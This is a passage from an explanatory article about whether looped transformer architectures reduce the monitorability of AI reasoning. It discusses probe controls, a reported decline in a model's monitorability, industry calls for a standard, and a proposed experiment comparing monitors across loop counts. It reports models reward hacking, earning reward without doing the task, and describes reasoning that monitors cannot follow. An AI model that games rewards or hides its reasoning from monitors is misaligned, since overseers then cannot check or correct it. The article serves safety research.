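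*Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) used a different control. It gave small models pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear function, and trained probes to find the function's least-squares solution in the state after each loop. The control used functions whose weights were all fixed at 1, so a probe could learn only general statistics of the inputs. The paper treated the gap between the two results, rather than the probes' scores alone, as evidence that the loops had used the examples.

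Fatima's model is about 600 times smaller than Ouro-1.4B, too small to form the many-step plans that worry people about hidden reasoning. Her experiment also covers only one kind of leak, which the input revealed so completely that no probe on the loop states could have done better. It therefore doesn't show whether loop states help when the input reveals less. But probes on larger models need controls too, because in Ouro itself, features of the question predicted whether an answer would be correct about as well as the hidden states did.

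A probe is sometimes unnecessary because the output already reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a blog post, describes a small experiment in which a model learned simple arithmetic through the same reinforcement-learning method. The ways it found to earn reward without doing the task were mostly crude and easy to spot. Subtler ones almost never came up in training, so training could not reinforce them, and the probes added little. Probes on loop states should be most useful for behaviour that neither the prompt nor the output reveals, but small experiments rarely produce such behaviour.

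### Astra's reported decline

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, gives some detail on the decline in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. The finding rests largely on adversarial tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

The comparison can't show that looping caused this difference, because even if Astra does loop, as reported, it differs from Sol in many other ways. OpenAI describes changes to the pre-training data and to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and Astra is also the more capable model. Any of these could affect what Astra writes, though looping might also have contributed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had already treated reinforcement learning, pre-training and the amount of computation at the time of answering as factors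 that may affect monitorability.

According to Fortune, several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to help create an industry standard for monitorability.

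Setting a standard of that kind would require knowing how much looping matters, and Redwood Research has asked companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. A controlled comparison is feasible at 7 billion parameters, because the LoopCoder models differ only in the number of loops. Their developers would have to train the one-loop model to write out its reasoning in the same way as the two-loop model, give both the same tasks, and count how often the same monitor catches misbehaviour in each at the same rate of false alarms. They could also count the written tokens to find out whether looping shortens the text. To separate the effect of depth from that of reusing weights, they could also test an ordinary model with 28 separate layers. If the monitor did worse on the two-loop model than on the one-loop model, but equally badly on the 28-layer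 one, the likely cause would be the added depth and not the reuse of weights.
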